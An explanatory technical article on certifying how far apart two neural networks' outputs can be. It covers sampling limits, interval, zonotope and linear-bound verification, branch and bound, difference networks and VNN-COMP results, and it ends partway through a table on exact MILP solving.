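# Certified bounds on the difference between two neural networks

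## What a certified difference bound says that testing cannot

A certified difference bound is a proven limit on how far apart the outputs of two neural networks can be when both receive the same input. The limit holds for every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tried. Usually, one network is an extensively tested original and the other is a smaller, faster or retrained version that is about to replace it. The methods for computing these bounds come from formal verification, a branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits mathematically rather than testing them on examples.

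### Networks, input regions and the quantity to bound

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b (an affine map), then applies a non-linear activation function σ to each number separately. Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2019) write layer i as z_i = σ(W_i·z_(i−1) + b_i) in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of methods for single networks. Each entry of z_i is a neuron. The usual activation function in this field is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

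A ReLU network's function consists of many flat pieces that meet at creases, and two similar networks can have their creases in different places. If the networks had no activation functions, each would be a single affine map, and comparing them would take one subtraction.

A very small pair, f and g, shows the effect. Both take two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1:

f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2)

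g(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + ReLU(0.9·x1 − x2)

Each network has two hidden neurons and outputs their sum. One neuron computes x1 + x2, which is never negative here, so its ReLU has no effect. The networks differ in a single weight, which is 1 in f and 0.9 in g, the kind of small change that retraining produces.

A claim must hold for every input in the input region X. This region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate of the input. For f and g, it is the unit square. For an image classifier, the box might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel.

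When a network has several outputs, f(x) − g(x) is a list of numbers, and a norm turns that list into a single size. The maximum norm takes the largest absolute entry, and the Euclidean norm takes the square root of the sum of squares. The quantity of interest is then

D = the maximum, over all x in X, of ‖f(x) − g(x)‖.

A sound bound is any computed number B that D cannot exceed. For f and g, 5 is a sound bound, though a useless one. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) define the task as proving that |f'(x) − f(x)| < ε for all x in X, where ε is a small tolerance. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) call two networks that satisfy this condition ε-equivalent, and allow the difference to be measured in any of the usual norms.

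We can work out D by hand for the small pair. Where x2 is at least x1, both ReLUs output 0 and the gap is 0. Where x2 lies between 0.9·x1 and x1, only the ReLU in f is active, and the gap is x1 − x2, which is at most 0.1·x1. Where x2 is below 0.9·x1, both ReLUs are active and the gap is 0.1·x1. So D = 0.1, attained at the corner (1, 0), where f gives 2 and g gives 1.9.

### What samples establish

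Suppose a tester does not know this and runs both networks. Both give 0.7 at (0.2, 0.5) and 1.3 at (0.4, 0.9), and they would agree at every other test point in the half of the square where x2 is at least x1. At (0.5, 0.2), f gives 1.0 and g gives 0.95, so the tester learns that D is at least 0.05. Testing more points can raise this lower bound, but the largest gap in a sample does not, on its own, give an upper bound on D.

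A directed search finds bigger gaps than random points do. The standard one, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input in whichever direction makes the violation worse and pulls it back whenever it leaves the region. This search can still miss violations. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SoundnessBench, a set of tasks in which the designers deliberately embedded counterexamples that this kind of search has trouble finding. SoundnessBench is meant to catch verifiers that wrongly claim a proof, and it works because a failed search doesn't prove that there are no counterexamples.

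Random samples do support one firm statement, about how common disagreement is. Say that two networks "disagree" on an input when their gap reaches ε, and let p be the share of inputs on which this happens. If each test input is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, one draw misses the disagreement with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

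(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n once n is above 30 or so.

The same formula is familiar from medicine. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive it for small trials in which no patient suffers the side effect under study. For instance, if none of seven patients develops hearing loss, the true rate is below 31% at 90% confidence. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless.

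Now suppose n = 1,000,000 and the test finds no disagreement. The disagreeing share is then at most about three in a million, at 95% confidence. Suppose also that the networks have ten inputs, each between 0 and 1, and disagree only inside a cube of side 0.01. The cube's volume is 0.01^10 = 10^−20, so a million uniform draws will almost certainly miss it; the chance of a hit is about 10^−14. The bound on the disagreeing share is still correct, but it doesn't limit how much the networks differ inside the cube. Hitting the cube with 95% probability would take about 3 × 10^20 draws, or about 9,500 years at a billion draws per second.

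Li, Song and Li (2026) argue in *SimCert* that for many purposes a region that small doesn't matter. They accept that accuracy figures are inadequate for safety-critical uses, but they find worst-case claims "overly stringent", since one rare input can make an otherwise excellent compressed model fail. Two compressed networks may both fail, they say, even if one deviates on 0.5% of inputs and the other on 10%. They would rather certify that the gap stays within ε on at least a share γ of the region. In the small pair, for example, the worst-case claim with ε = 0.09 is false, yet the gap stays within 0.09 on 91.4% of the square.

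Their argument is good when inputs arrive at random from a known distribution, but much weaker when they don't. A faulty sensor can hold a system at one odd input for hours, and an attacker will look for the bad cube and then use it every time. A share also depends on the distribution used to compute it, and the inputs a model receives in use are rarely distributed like the ones its developers tested. A worst-case bound requires no assumption about where inputs come from, as long as they stay inside the region.

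### Why a fine grid is not the answer

Points can yield a ceiling if one also knows how fast the gap can change between them. A Lipschitz constant supplies that knowledge: it is the largest factor by which a function can magnify the distance between two inputs. Cut the region into cells of width w and evaluate the gap at the centre of each cell. No point is further than w/2 from a centre, measured in the largest coordinate, so if the difference f − g has Lipschitz constant L,

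D ≤ (largest gap at any centre) + L·w/2.

The weights give an upper limit on L. A ReLU never increases a distance, so in the maximum norm a layer can magnify distances by at most its largest row sum of absolute weights. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this fact to bound the gap between a pruned model and its original. Each of f's two layers has row sums of at most 2, so f magnifies distances by at most 2 × 2 = 4. The same limit holds for g, so 4 + 4 = 8 is a safe value of L for the difference.

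With cells of width 0.1, the unit square needs 100 evaluations. The largest gap at a centre is 0.095, so the bound is 0.095 + 8 × 0.05 = 0.495, about five times the true maximum difference. With cells of width 0.01, it needs 10,000 evaluations, and the bound drops to 0.0995 + 8 × 0.005 = 0.1395. This is a certified difference bound, and in two dimensions it takes very little computation.

The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With cells of width 0.1, a network with d inputs needs 10^d evaluations. Ten inputs need ten billion, which is feasible, but twenty need 10^20, which would take about 3,200 years at a billion per second. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and needs 10^784. Even with coarser cells that only divide each side in half, the image needs about 10^236. The weight-based constant also tends to grow with every layer, because the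 row sums multiply, so a deep network would need far finer cells than these to get a useful bound.

### The three answers of a verifier

Formal verifiers avoid the grid by passing whole sets of inputs through the layers at once. They usually do this with a relaxation, a simpler shape with straight sides that encloses everything a ReLU can output. This can make the result loose, as it was with the grid, which affects the results a verifier can return.

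The user normally fixes a tolerance ε and asks whether the gap stays below it everywhere in X. ReluDiff, the tool that Paulsen and his co-authors built, returns one of three results: verified, falsified (with a counterexample, an actual input where the claim fails) or unknown. The finer grid on f and g can produce all of them:

| Question | Evidence from the finer grid | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the gap always below 0.15? | The bound is 0.1395 | Proved |
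| Is the gap always below 0.08? | The gap is 0.0995 at (0.995, 0.005) | Refuted |
| Is the gap always below 0.12? | The bound is too high, and no centre is a counterexample | Unknown |

The third claim is true, since D = 0.1. The method is just too coarse to show it.

Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if a property really holds whenever the verifier reports that it holds. They call it complete if it never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that isn't there. The grid with a fixed width is sound and incomplete. So are most fast methods, and some of them also produce false alarms. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens. A loose enclosure contains outputs that the network can never produce, and the verifier reports one of these as a violation. Anyone can check for a false alarm by running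 the networks on the proposed input. To tighten a loose enclosure, the verifier has to split the problem into smaller cases and bound each of them again, which can take very long.

A claimed proof can't be checked this quickly. The organisers of VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for these tools, designed its scoring with this difference in mind. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools contradict each other, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of having tools produce checkable proofs as well.

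Complete verifiers for ReLU networks exist. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes a procedure for pairs of networks that generalises the hand calculation above. The procedure splits the region until both networks are affine on every piece, then compares the two formulas on each piece. Since a finite network has finitely many creases, the procedure ends with either a certificate of equivalence or a counterexample.

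A procedure that is guaranteed to end can still take impossibly long, however. A network with N ReLU neurons has up to 2^N patterns of active and inactive neurons. The ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, a standard test case in this field, have only 300 neurons each, but 2^300 is about 10^90. Most of those patterns never occur, but no known shortcut works in every case. Teuber and colleagues report that deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that a counterexample is quick to check once found, but no known method settles every instance in time polynomial in the size of the networks.

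Timeouts also occur on ordinary research models, so even a complete verifier sometimes returns "unknown" when the user has a deadline. One benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 uses six image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easy to certify. The competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about these classifiers, and it ran out of time on 2,994 of them, or 5%. On one of the six models, it ran out of time on 14%. Each question was about a single network.

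### Who needs such a bound, and what it requires

Certified difference bounds are mainly used by people who have validated a model and then have to change it. Pruning removes weights or whole neurons, and quantization stores the weights with fewer digits. Retraining adjusts the weights on new data. Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher". Paulsen and colleagues complain that developers of compressed networks usually offer only empirical evidence that nothing went wrong. With a certified bound, people can apply what they have already established about the old model to the new one. If the original's output stays below 15 everywhere in the input region, and the two networks' outputs differ by less than 0.1 there, the replacement's output stays below 15.1 and that limit doesn't have to be validated again.

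Teuber and colleagues apply their method to pruned networks that classify jets of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Other uses have little to do with compression. Software that runs a network on encrypted data may have to replace each activation function with a polynomial, and *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) bounds how much the polynomial version can differ from the original. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model by extracting a "circuit", a small part of the network thought to produce the behaviour they are studying. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that the circuit's logit for the correct class (its score before conversion to a probability) differs from the full model's by at most a tolerance δ throughout a continuous neighbourhood of an input. Standard tools are starting to support such comparisons. VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version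 of the common format for verification questions, lets one question refer to several networks.

All of these users have the weights of both networks, which the calculation requires. Someone with only query access to one of the models has to rely on sampling and the 3/n rule. The certificate also holds only inside its region. For f and g, the bound of 0.1 is exact on the unit square, but at (10, 0) f gives 20 and g gives 19, a gap ten times as large. A small gap is no evidence that either network is right, since a faithful copy reproduces the original's mistakes.

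## How the outputs of one network are bounded over a region

Most methods for comparing two networks build on methods for bounding the outputs of one. Given an input region, these methods compute a range for each neuron, and then for the output, that is certain to contain every value it can take over that region. Finding the exact range is hard in general. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Fast verifiers therefore compute a range that may be wider than the exact one, and most work in this field tries to narrow it.

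*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses the small network f as a running example. The network equals x1 + x2 where x2 is at least x1, and 2·x1 elsewhere, so its true range on the unit square is [0, 2].

### Intervals

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, stores a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each neuron. At an affine layer, it finds the smallest possible sum by multiplying each positive weight by its input's lower limit and each negative weight by its input's upper limit. Swapping the limits gives the largest possible sum. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so it turns [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

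In f, the neuron x1 + x2 has the range [0, 2], so its ReLU changes nothing. The neuron x1 − x2 ranges from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1, so its ReLU output is in [0, 1]. Adding the two ranges gives [0, 3] for the output.

The upper limit is 3 instead of 2 because the method treats the two neurons as independent. The sum x1 + x2 reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1), while x1 − x2 reaches 1 only at (1, 0). No input reaches both maxima, but separate intervals can't represent that. In a deep network the bounds get looser with each layer, since each one starts from ranges that are already too wide.

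The advantage is speed. Bounding a network this way costs about as much as running it twice.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps the connection between neurons that intervals lose. It describes each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of symbols e1, e2 and so on, where each symbol stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1. All neurons share the same symbols. For the unit square, the inputs are

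x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·e2.

An affine layer acts on the centres and coefficients directly, and this step loses nothing. The two hidden neurons of f become

x1 + x2 = 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2

x1 − x2 = 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2.

A neuron's range extends above and below its centre by the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. This gives [0, 2] and [−1, 1], the same as before.

A ReLU whose input is never negative leaves the expression unchanged, and one whose input is never positive replaces it with 0. A neuron is unstable if its input range [l, u] includes both negative and positive values. The ReLU's graph bends at 0 within that range, so a weighted sum of symbols can't represent the output exactly, and the zonotope needs a relaxation.

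The standard relaxation is a band between two parallel lines. The graph runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). Since it bends upwards, the straight line between its two ends never goes below it. This is the upper line:

y = u(x − l)/(u − l).

Call its slope λ = u/(u − l), which lies between 0 and 1. The parallel line through the origin, y = λx, never goes above the graph. For positive x, λx is at most x, and for negative x, λx is below 0. The true output therefore always lies between λx and λx − λl. (As l is negative, −λl is a positive number, the vertical height of the band.) The zonotope follows the middle of the band and adds a new symbol that can reach either edge:

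ReLU(x) becomes λx − λl/2 − (λl/2)·e_new.

For the unstable neuron in f, l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5 and −λl/2 = 0.25. Its output becomes

0.25 + 0.25·e1 − 0.25·e2 + 0.25·e3,

and the output of the whole network becomes

1.25 + 0.75·e1 + 0.25·e2 + 0.25·e3.

The coefficients add up to 1.25, so the range is [0, 2.5]. Athavale and her co-authors print 0.5 instead of 0.25 for both the centre and the new coefficient, and get [0, 3]. Their range is still sound, because a wider band also contains the ReLU, but it is no tighter than the range from intervals. The standard formula, which Teuber and colleagues also use, gives a tighter range than intervals on this example.

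A zonotope also gives an output range for each individual input. Setting e1 = 1 and e2 = −1 selects the corner (1, 0) and leaves only e3 free. The zonotope then bounds the output between 1.5 and 2, and the true output is 2. This matters for pairs of networks because both can use the same e1 and e2 for their shared input.

Zonotopes take more memory and time than intervals. Each input and each unstable neuron adds a symbol, and every later neuron may need a coefficient for every symbol. With intervals, a layer connecting 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others takes about two million multiplications. With 784 pixels as inputs and 3,000 unstable neurons in earlier layers, the zonotope has 3,784 symbols, and the same layer takes nearly four billion multiplications.

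### Linear bounds carried backwards

CROWN (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) and DeepPoly (Singh, Gehr et al., 2019) bound each ReLU with two straight lines, one above and one below. Unlike the lines of the zonotope's band, these don't have to be parallel. For each neuron, the verifier stores both lines and the range [l, u] it used to draw them.

To find an upper limit for the output, the verifier writes it as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It then replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its lower line. This gives a weighted sum of the ReLUs' inputs, which are exact affine functions of the previous layer's outputs. The verifier repeats these substitutions until only the network's inputs are left. A linear expression over a box reaches its maximum at a corner, and the signs of the coefficients determine which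 corner. For a lower limit, the verifier swaps the roles of the two lines.

For f, the upper line is 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.5, so

f ≤ x1 + x2 + 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.5 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5 ≤ 2.5.

Any line αx with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. This gives

f ≥ x1 + x2 + α(x1 − x2) = (1 + α)x1 + (1 − α)x2 ≥ 0.

The result is [0, 2.5] again.

| Method | What it stores for each neuron | Range for f |
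|---|---|---|
| Intervals | A lower and an upper limit | [0, 3] |
| Zonotope | A centre and one coefficient per symbol | [0, 2.5] |
| Backward linear bounds | A line above, a line below and a range | [0, 2.5] |
| True range | | [0, 2] |

The backward method needs a hidden neuron's range before it can draw the lines around that neuron. It gets the range by running the same procedure from that neuron back to the inputs, so the work grows with the square of the number of layers. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, each side of the bounds takes 45 products of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, or 45 billion multiplications. A graphics card (GPU) does this in well under a second, but it would be slow on a laptop's processor.

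### Choosing the slopes

The slope α made no difference to the range of f. It does matter for other claims about the same network. Take the claim that f is at least 2·x1 everywhere, which is true. The lower line gives

f − 2·x1 ≥ (1 − α)(x2 − x1),

and the right-hand side can be as low as −(1 − α). With α = 0.5 the verifier can only show that f − 2·x1 is at least −0.5, so it can't prove the claim. With α = 1 the bound is 0 and the proof goes through. For the equally true claim that f is at least x1 + x2, the best slope is α = 0. The zonotope above has a fixed slope of 0.5 and gets −0.5 for both claims.

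As a rule of thumb, DeepPoly sets α to 1 if u is larger than −l, and to 0 otherwise. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes to suit the claim being checked. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the tool tightens the bounds for the hidden layers and the output together, using gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement used to train networks. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the tool can stop this search at any point and use the bounds it has found.

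### Why looking at one neuron at a time isn't enough

No choice of α brings the upper limit for f below 2.5. The upper line is already the lowest possible straight line above that ReLU.

A tighter shape around the ReLU would not help either. The smallest convex shape that contains its graph is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). For the range [−1, 1], the triangle has an area of 0.5, compared with 1 for the zonotope's band and 2 for the box that intervals use. But a verifier that used the triangle would still get a bound of 2.5 for f. At x1 = x2 = 1, the neuron's input is 0 and the ReLU outputs 0, but the triangle allows any output up to 0.5. Adding x1 + x2 = 2 gives 2.5.

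Salman, Yang and colleagues named this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). They calculated the best bounds that single-neuron relaxations can give for a range of image classifiers, and found that much of the gap to the true values remained even with these bounds.

To do better, a verifier has to use information that the neuron's own input doesn't contain. In f, the output of the ReLU can never exceed 1 − x2, because x1 is at most 1 and x2 is too. Adding this constraint gives

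f ≤ x1 + x2 + (1 − x2) = 1 + x1 ≤ 2,

which is exact. The constraint depends on x2 itself, and not just on the difference x1 − x2. A constraint like this, which removes impossible points without removing any real ones, is known as a cutting plane. α,β-CROWN includes two methods for adding them, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

Baader and colleagues (2024) later showed that rewriting a network to compute the same function differently does not generally remove this limit. Even for a function as simple as max(x1, x2), which appears in f = x1 + max(x1, x2), no ReLU network exists on which single-neuron relaxations are always exact. Mao and colleagues (2026) extended the negative result to relaxations that cover several neurons at once, but found that these can become exact if the verifier also divides up the input region.

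### Splitting into cases

The other way to get a tighter bound is to split on an unstable neuron. The verifier splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0. In each case the ReLU is a straight line and needs no relaxation. In the first case f = 2·x1, and in the second f = x1 + x2. Neither exceeds 2 in the square, so a single split yields the exact range.

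Branch and bound applies this repeatedly. The verifier computes bounds for a case, closes the case if they prove the claim, and splits it again if they don't. Proving that f stays below 2.6 takes no splits, and proving that it stays below 2.2 takes one. A good bound often closes a case long before every neuron has been settled.

The verifier can also use the condition that defines a case. Suppose the goal is to show that f is at least x1 + x2 in the case where the neuron is active. In that case f − (x1 + x2) = x1 − x2, which can be as low as −1 over the whole square but is at least 0 wherever the neuron is active. β-CROWN, the part of the tool that handles such conditions, subtracts β(x1 − x2) from this expression, where β ≥ 0. Within the case this can only lower the value, so a lower bound on the new expression is also a lower bound on the old one. With β = 1 the new expression is 0, which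 proves the claim without working out the exact shape of the case. The β values are adjustable in the same way as the slopes.

A verifier can split the input region instead. Cutting the unit square into left and right halves lowers the upper limit for f from 2.5 to about 2.33. With small squares of width w, the limit is 2 + w/2, because the square in the corner at (1, 1) always contains part of the crease. Proving that f stays below 2.01 takes squares narrower than 0.02 in that corner, whereas one split on the neuron is enough. Splitting the input works well when a network has few inputs but many neurons. PyRAT, a zonotope-based tool from the French research institute CEA-List, splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of larger ones.

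Recent progress has come partly from avoiding unnecessary work on cases. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the α,β-CROWN team describes an addition called Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a case that are already proved and tightens the ranges of hidden neurons in the rest. The team reports that it cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

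### Training networks that are easy to bound

The tightness of the bounds depends on the weights, and two networks that compute the same function can have very different bounds. The neuron x1 + x2 in f is stable, so it adds no new symbol to the zonotope. But any number t also equals 1 + ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(1 − t). Rewriting x1 + x2 this way leaves f unchanged at every input but replaces one stable neuron with two unstable ones. Each adds a symbol with a coefficient of size 0.25, and the zonotope's range for f grows from [0, 2.5] to [−0.5, 3].

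Relusplitter, a benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026, takes a network already used to test verifiers and deliberately makes stable neurons unstable without changing the function the network computes. This makes the same property harder to verify.

Certified training puts a box around each training example, bounds the network's outputs over the box, usually with intervals, and lowers the worst error that those bounds allow, whereas ordinary training lowers the error only on the examples themselves. This favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. An interval pass takes so little compute that developers can run one at every training step. Intervals then suit the trained network, though they would give very loose bounds on an ordinary one.

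This reduces accuracy. The developers of the six VNN-COMP image classifiers mentioned earlier trained them with MTL-IBP, which mixes the interval-based error with the error on adversarial examples. Ladner and colleagues report the classifiers' results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When each pixel may change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range, the smaller of two networks classifies 83.5% of unaltered test images correctly, and the verifier can certify that 66.0% are classified correctly and keep their class under every allowed change. At 8/255, these figures drop to 57.2% and 35.5%.

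Timeouts can make such comparisons inconclusive. At 2/255, the wider network is more accurate than the smaller one on unaltered images, at 85.4%, but has a lower certified accuracy, at 60.3%. It isn't necessarily less robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% for the smaller network. If all the timed-out images were robust, the wider network would be robust on 74.6% of images and the smaller one on 72.6%.

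### What verifiers handle now

The VNN-COMP competition gives the best overall view of what these methods can do. In 2025 it ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 questions, most of them about a single network. α,β-CROWN won both years. In the main track of 2026 it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It ran on one GPU with 24 GB of memory, and many benchmarks allowed no more than about two minutes per question.

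The average hides large differences between benchmarks. These are the winner's results on seven of them:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
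| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The original verification runs on the ACAS Xu networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools can now resolve all 186 verification questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

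The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the table has 138 million, and the tool proved every claim about it, including some in which all the pixels may change. The smallest has 275, yet only two of the 13 tools proved anything about it. A large network may have few unstable neurons over a tiny region, while nearly all the neurons in a small network can be unstable over a wide one. The type of network also matters. No tool proved any claim about the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are nearly all −1 or 1 and whose activation function is discontinuous.

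The benchmarks for the image classifiers and the vision transformers exclude every question that plain CROWN could already prove, so the tools solved a smaller share than they would have on an unfiltered set of images.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, indicates roughly how much the splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples, tries CROWN and then CROWN with optimised slopes, and stops if neither produces a proof. It proved 544 claims in the main track, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Part of that gap is due to the filtering and part to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, it proved 120 of the 121 claims that the winner proved, so splitting was hardly needed there. On ACAS Xu, it proved only 54 of 139.

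Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines zonotopes, optimised slopes and splitting, and solved 3,108 questions in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner. It received no penalties in that track, while α,β-CROWN received one, on SoundnessBench.

A clean record is stronger evidence of soundness on some benchmarks than on others. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. Ladner and colleagues don't explain the difference. The benchmark's designers removed nearly all the questions with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier.

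## Comparing two networks with tools built for one

The zonotope method gave an output range of [0, 2.5] for f. The same steps give a range for g, and the quickest way to bound the difference between f and g is to subtract one range from the other.

### Subtracting the output ranges

In g, the neuron 0.9·x1 − x2 ranges from −1 to 0.9. Its slope λ is therefore 0.9/1.9, or about 0.474, and its relaxation adds a new symbol, e4 (f's relaxation already uses e3). The output of g becomes

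1.213 + 0.713·e1 + 0.263·e2 + 0.237·e4,

with the range [0, 2.43]. The difference f − g would be largest if f took its highest value while g took its lowest, and smallest in the opposite case. This puts it in [−2.43, 2.50], while the true difference lies in [0, 0.1].

Tighter ranges would barely help, because the exact range of both networks on the unit square is [0, 2], and subtracting exact ranges still gives [−2, 2]. The subtraction can combine values from different inputs, such as f(1, 1) = 2 and g(0, 0) = 0. The result therefore reflects how much each output varies over the region, not how far apart the outputs are at the same input.

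Splitting the input region into squares shrinks both ranges, but the squares have to be small everywhere, so this is in effect the grid again. Where x2 is above x1, both networks equal x1 + x2, which varies by 2w across a square of width w. Proving that the gap stays below 0.15 therefore takes squares narrower than 0.075 even in this half of the region, where the networks are identical.

### The difference network

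Most of this error disappears if the verifier can use the fact that both networks receive the same input. The user can make this possible by building a difference network, a single network that feeds one input to both f and g and outputs f(x) − g(x). For this pair, it has four hidden neurons: x1 + x2 (twice), x1 − x2 and 0.9·x1 − x2. The last layer adds the two that belong to f and subtracts the two that belong to g. In deeper networks, each layer's new weight matrix holds the two original matrices in opposite corners and zeros everywhere else. An ordinary single-network verifier can then try to prove that |f − g| stays below ε.

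The two networks can have different widths. If they have different depths, the user pads the shallower one with layers that copy their input. This works because the output of a ReLU is never negative, so a second ReLU leaves it unchanged.

Since e1 and e2 describe the shared input, they mean the same thing in both halves of the difference network, and the verifier can subtract their coefficients:

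f − g = 0.037 + 0.037·e1 − 0.013·e2 + 0.25·e3 − 0.237·e4.

The range is now [−0.50, 0.57]. How much a verifier gains from the merger depends on what it stores for each neuron:

| Method | Bound on f − g |
|---|---|
| Subtracting interval ranges | [−2.90, 3.00] |
| Subtracting zonotope ranges | [−2.43, 2.50] |
| Difference network, intervals | [−2.90, 3.00] |
| Difference network, linear expressions, but a plain interval for each unstable ReLU | [−0.90, 1.00] |
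| Difference network, zonotope | [−0.50, 0.57] |
| Difference network, backward linear bounds with the best slopes | [−0.47, 0.55] |
| True range | [0, 0.10] |

Interval arithmetic cannot cancel terms that the two networks share, because intervals do not track how each neuron depends on the input. Even the term x1 + x2, which both networks compute identically, contributes [0, 2] − [0, 2] = [−2, 2] to the difference instead of 0.

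Paulsen and colleagues give an example with two hidden layers, in which the second network is the first with its weights rounded to whole numbers. They used ReluVal, a single-network verifier that replaces unstable ReLUs with plain intervals. Subtracting ReluVal's output ranges for the two networks gives [−25.76, 22.93], and running it on the difference network gives [−21.36, 19.13], which is only 17% narrower. At the unstable neurons, ReluVal stops tracking how their values depend on the input, and the next layer amplifies the resulting error.

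### Why the bound stops there

The symbols e3 and e4 account for 91% of the width of the zonotope for f − g. They represent the errors of the two ReLU relaxations, one in each network. These errors are closely related because the two neurons have almost the same input. But the verifier relaxes each ReLU separately and treats e3 and e4 as independent, so its bounds must cover the case where f's error is at its highest and g's is at its lowest.

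When f is compared with itself, the true difference is 0, but the verifier only bounds it within [−0.5, 0.5]. The coefficients of e1 and e2 cancel exactly. The two copies of f still have separate error symbols, each with a coefficient of size 0.25, and these do not cancel.

This also means the bound hardly improves as the networks become more alike. If the weight in g were 0.999 instead of 0.9, the true maximum difference would fall from 0.1 to 0.001, but the zonotope's bound would still be about [−0.50, 0.50]. That is a serious weakness for checking compressed or lightly retrained models, whose outputs are supposed to differ very little from the original's.

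Paulsen and colleagues tested existing verifiers by merging a network with an exact copy of itself and asking for a proof that the outputs agree to within a small ε. DeepPoly can't prove this however long it runs, because it is incomplete. ReluVal, which splits the input region until its bounds are tight enough, timed out after several hours. ReluDiff, which tracks the differences between matching neurons, finished in less than a second.

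A rough calculation with f shows why splitting the input takes so long. On a small square of width w that lies on the crease x1 = x2, the zonotope bounds f − f by w/2. Proving equality to within 0.001 therefore takes just over 500 squares, each narrower than 0.002, to cover the whole crease. That is easy with two inputs, but with five the crease is four-dimensional, and covering it takes on the order of 500^4 cells, or about 60 billion.

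Splitting on neurons works better, but the difference network has twice as many of them. If the two copies are identical and each has 10 unstable neurons, there are 2^20 combinations of signs, about a million. At most 2^10 = 1,024 can occur, because matching neurons always have the same sign. A verifier has to rule out the rest from the conditions that define each case, and a fast bounding method may fail to do so.

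### Exact solvers

Another option is to avoid relaxations and give both networks to a solver that handles each ReLU exactly. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) does this with a variable a that must be either 0 or 1. For a ReLU with input z in [l, u] and output y, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

The constraints force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. The solver looks for the input that maximises f − g. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would describe the triangle relaxation, and the bound for this pair would be 0.55. The solver tightens this bound by fixing the binary variables at 0 or 1.

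The small pair has one unstable ReLU in each network, so there are four combinations. The first three are the cases from the earlier hand calculation:

| ReLU in f | ReLU in g | Where this happens | f − g | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
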